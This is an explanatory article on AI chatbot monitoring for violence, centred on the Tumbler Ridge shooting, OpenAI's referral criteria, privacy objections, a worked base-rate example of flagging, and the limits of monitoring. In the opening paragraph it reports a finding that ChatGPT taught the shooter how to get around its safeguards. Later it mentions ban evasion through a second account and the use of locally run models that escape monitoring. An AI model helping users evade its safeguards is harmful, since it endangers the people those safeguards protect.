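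ChatGPT's role in the Tumbler Ridge shooting is still unclear. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes an American journalist's finding that the chatbot taught Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards. OpenAI refused to give the province her chat history. It is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

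British Columbia's government says that OpenAI representatives met its officials the day after the attack, at a meeting arranged earlier, and did not mention the shooter's ChatGPT account. They asked for a police contact the following day. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Canadian police confirmed OpenAI approached them only after the shooting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. According to DW, the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

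### New rules on referral

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring users. Several months before the letter, it had begun working with experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers can now refer a user who may be about to commit violence even if the conversation does not mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new rules.

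If OpenAI changed the rules some months before February 2026, it might have caught the case by reviewing accounts it had banned for violence under the old rules. O'Leary did not mention such a review.

In the letter, OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use, and get better at recognising people who return after a ban. Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

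The company set these rules itself and can change them again. British Columbia's case centres on a duty to warn that has never been applied to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). Florida's attorney general wants a law with heavy fines and payments to victims when a chatbot is involved in a crime, as Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports. In December 2026 a group of American prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards against people planning gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

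### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and most violent thoughts never lead to violence. Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, says that forcing companies to build a surveillance system for their users' conversations is "probably a bridge too far" (Al Jazeera, republished by Dominican Republic Post as *The chatbot murder guide*, 2026). OpenAI has raised a related concern, that an unexpected police visit can distress a young person and their family.

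One reply to Younes, which she takes seriously, is that AI gives people information that could help them kill on a large scale. Another is that some companies already scan conversations. For OpenAI, the argument is mainly about what should happen after its system has flagged a user and an employee has read the messages. The user has already lost some privacy by then, and not reporting them protects them from the police but not from the company. Younes's objection is stronger against a law that would require every company to start scanning.

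A wrong referral can still do harm. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from a dangerous one, and that a low threshold could flag a novelist working out a murder plot. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a user to San Francisco police over apparent threats against its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The man had claimed to own a rifle. He later told a newspaper that he was joking, and the police did not detain or charge him. The referral may have been a false alarm, or a sensible response to a threat that was too risky to ignore.

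### The base-rate problem

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something extremely rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 1 billion users and 100 of them are really planning an attack or directing someone else to carry one out. A filter catches 99 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else:

real cases flagged = 100 × 0.99 = 99

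innocent users flagged = 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flagged user in 10,000 is dangerous. No police force could usefully visit a million people to find 99.

Later stages of review change this a lot. Suppose a slower automated check reads each flagged user's conversations in full, and then a person reviews the users who remain. Suppose also that each stage keeps 90 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the innocent users who reach it.

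| After this stage | Real cases left | Innocent users left | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 99 | 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Slower automated check | 89 | 10,000 | About 1 in 113 |
| Human review | 80 | 100 | About 4 in 9 |

The police would now receive 180 names, which is manageable, and almost half would be real cases. But reviewers would have dismissed 19 of the 99 real cases that the first filter caught. This is how Van Rootselaar's account was missed, since the automated system flagged it but human reviewers did not pass it on.

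If the company loosened the last stage so that reviewers kept 95 percent of the real cases but also 5 percent of the innocent users, it would refer about 85 real cases and 500 innocent people to the police. This would find four or five more dangerous users but add 400 more unnecessary referrals. Many people would accept that trade-off to prevent a school shooting, though perhaps not if the extra referrals fell mainly on teenagers and people with mental illnesses.

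The example assumes that each stage adds new information. If the second check makes the same mistakes as the first, it will also flag a novelist whom the filter wrongly flagged, and it will flag far more than 1 percent of the innocent users. Police records can help because they may show previous threats or access to weapons. Flags are also more likely to be correct when the company starts with a smaller, higher-risk group. A user who opens a new account after a ban for violent content is much more likely to be dangerous than a user chosen at random, so repeat accounts deserve closer review than a first flag. Without a base rate, the 38 flags on Gavalas's account are hard to judge.

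### Bans and prevented attacks

Monitoring leads to banned accounts and deleted channels, but its success depends on whether it prevents attacks, which is much harder to show. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar in June 2025, but she opened another account and carried out the attack eight months later.

It can also be unclear whether a model's refusal stopped an operation. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

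OpenAI rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far their messages spread, which gives a rough measure of propaganda's outcomes. It put the Chinese campaigns it described in June 2026 in the lowest category. The African propaganda campaign reached category 4 because real news websites had published its articles. There is no comparable scale for recruitment. An AI developer would need help from messaging services and the police to count how many people replied to a handler, how many accepted a task and how many carried it out.

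The clearest evidence that an attack was prevented comes from what the plotters do after an intervention. In the UFC case, the suspects had allegedly called their plan a "work trip". After the FBI arrested some of them, the others told each other that the trip was cancelled, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. If the allegations are true, this is good evidence that the FBI's investigation and arrests stopped the plan, but it does not show that Telegram or any other platform alerted the authorities.

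Platform monitoring has had some smaller successes. Trend Micro found that the cryptocurrency scheme behind the fake veteran's channel ended before it earned a significant amount. Meta probably prevented some propaganda from spreading by removing new pages that had almost no followers.

The most useful new figures a developer could publish would be how many users it reported to police, how many of them the police judged dangerous, and how many people it decided not to report who later committed violence. These figures would not show how many attacks the reports prevented, because some of the people the police judged dangerous would never have acted. O'Leary promised more transparency about OpenAI's reports to police.

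### Private models and encrypted chats

A developer cannot monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs on private hardware. The Chinese official's progress reports described an operation that used locally run AI models and had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI learned about it only because one person also used ChatGPT. Other such operations may not include anyone who does the same.

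An AI handler running on a criminal's own computer still has to contact people through a messaging service or a marketplace, and pay them somehow. Monitoring by those companies therefore matters more as downloadable models improve.

End-to-end encryption removes another source of evidence, because the messaging service cannot read its users' messages. Encryption stopped the FBI from reading the Garland gunman's messages, but investigators sometimes obtain encrypted messages. American prosecutors charged an Iranian and two Canadians over a murder-for-hire plot run through an encrypted service, and quoted the men's messages about "jobs" and "equipment" from December 2020 and January 2021. Iran Watch's *One Iranian and Two Canadian Nationals Indicted in Murder-for-Hire Scheme* reproduces the Justice Department's statement that it had disrupted the plot.

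Much recruitment also has to take place in public, because a group that wants new followers has to publish something, and the police can read it too. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged an alleged member of the Terrorgram Collective, a group that promotes extremist violence on Telegram, with soliciting the murder of federal officials. Once a conversation becomes private, detection depends largely on the people in it, as in Rochester, where Emanuel Lutchman's accomplices were informing on him.
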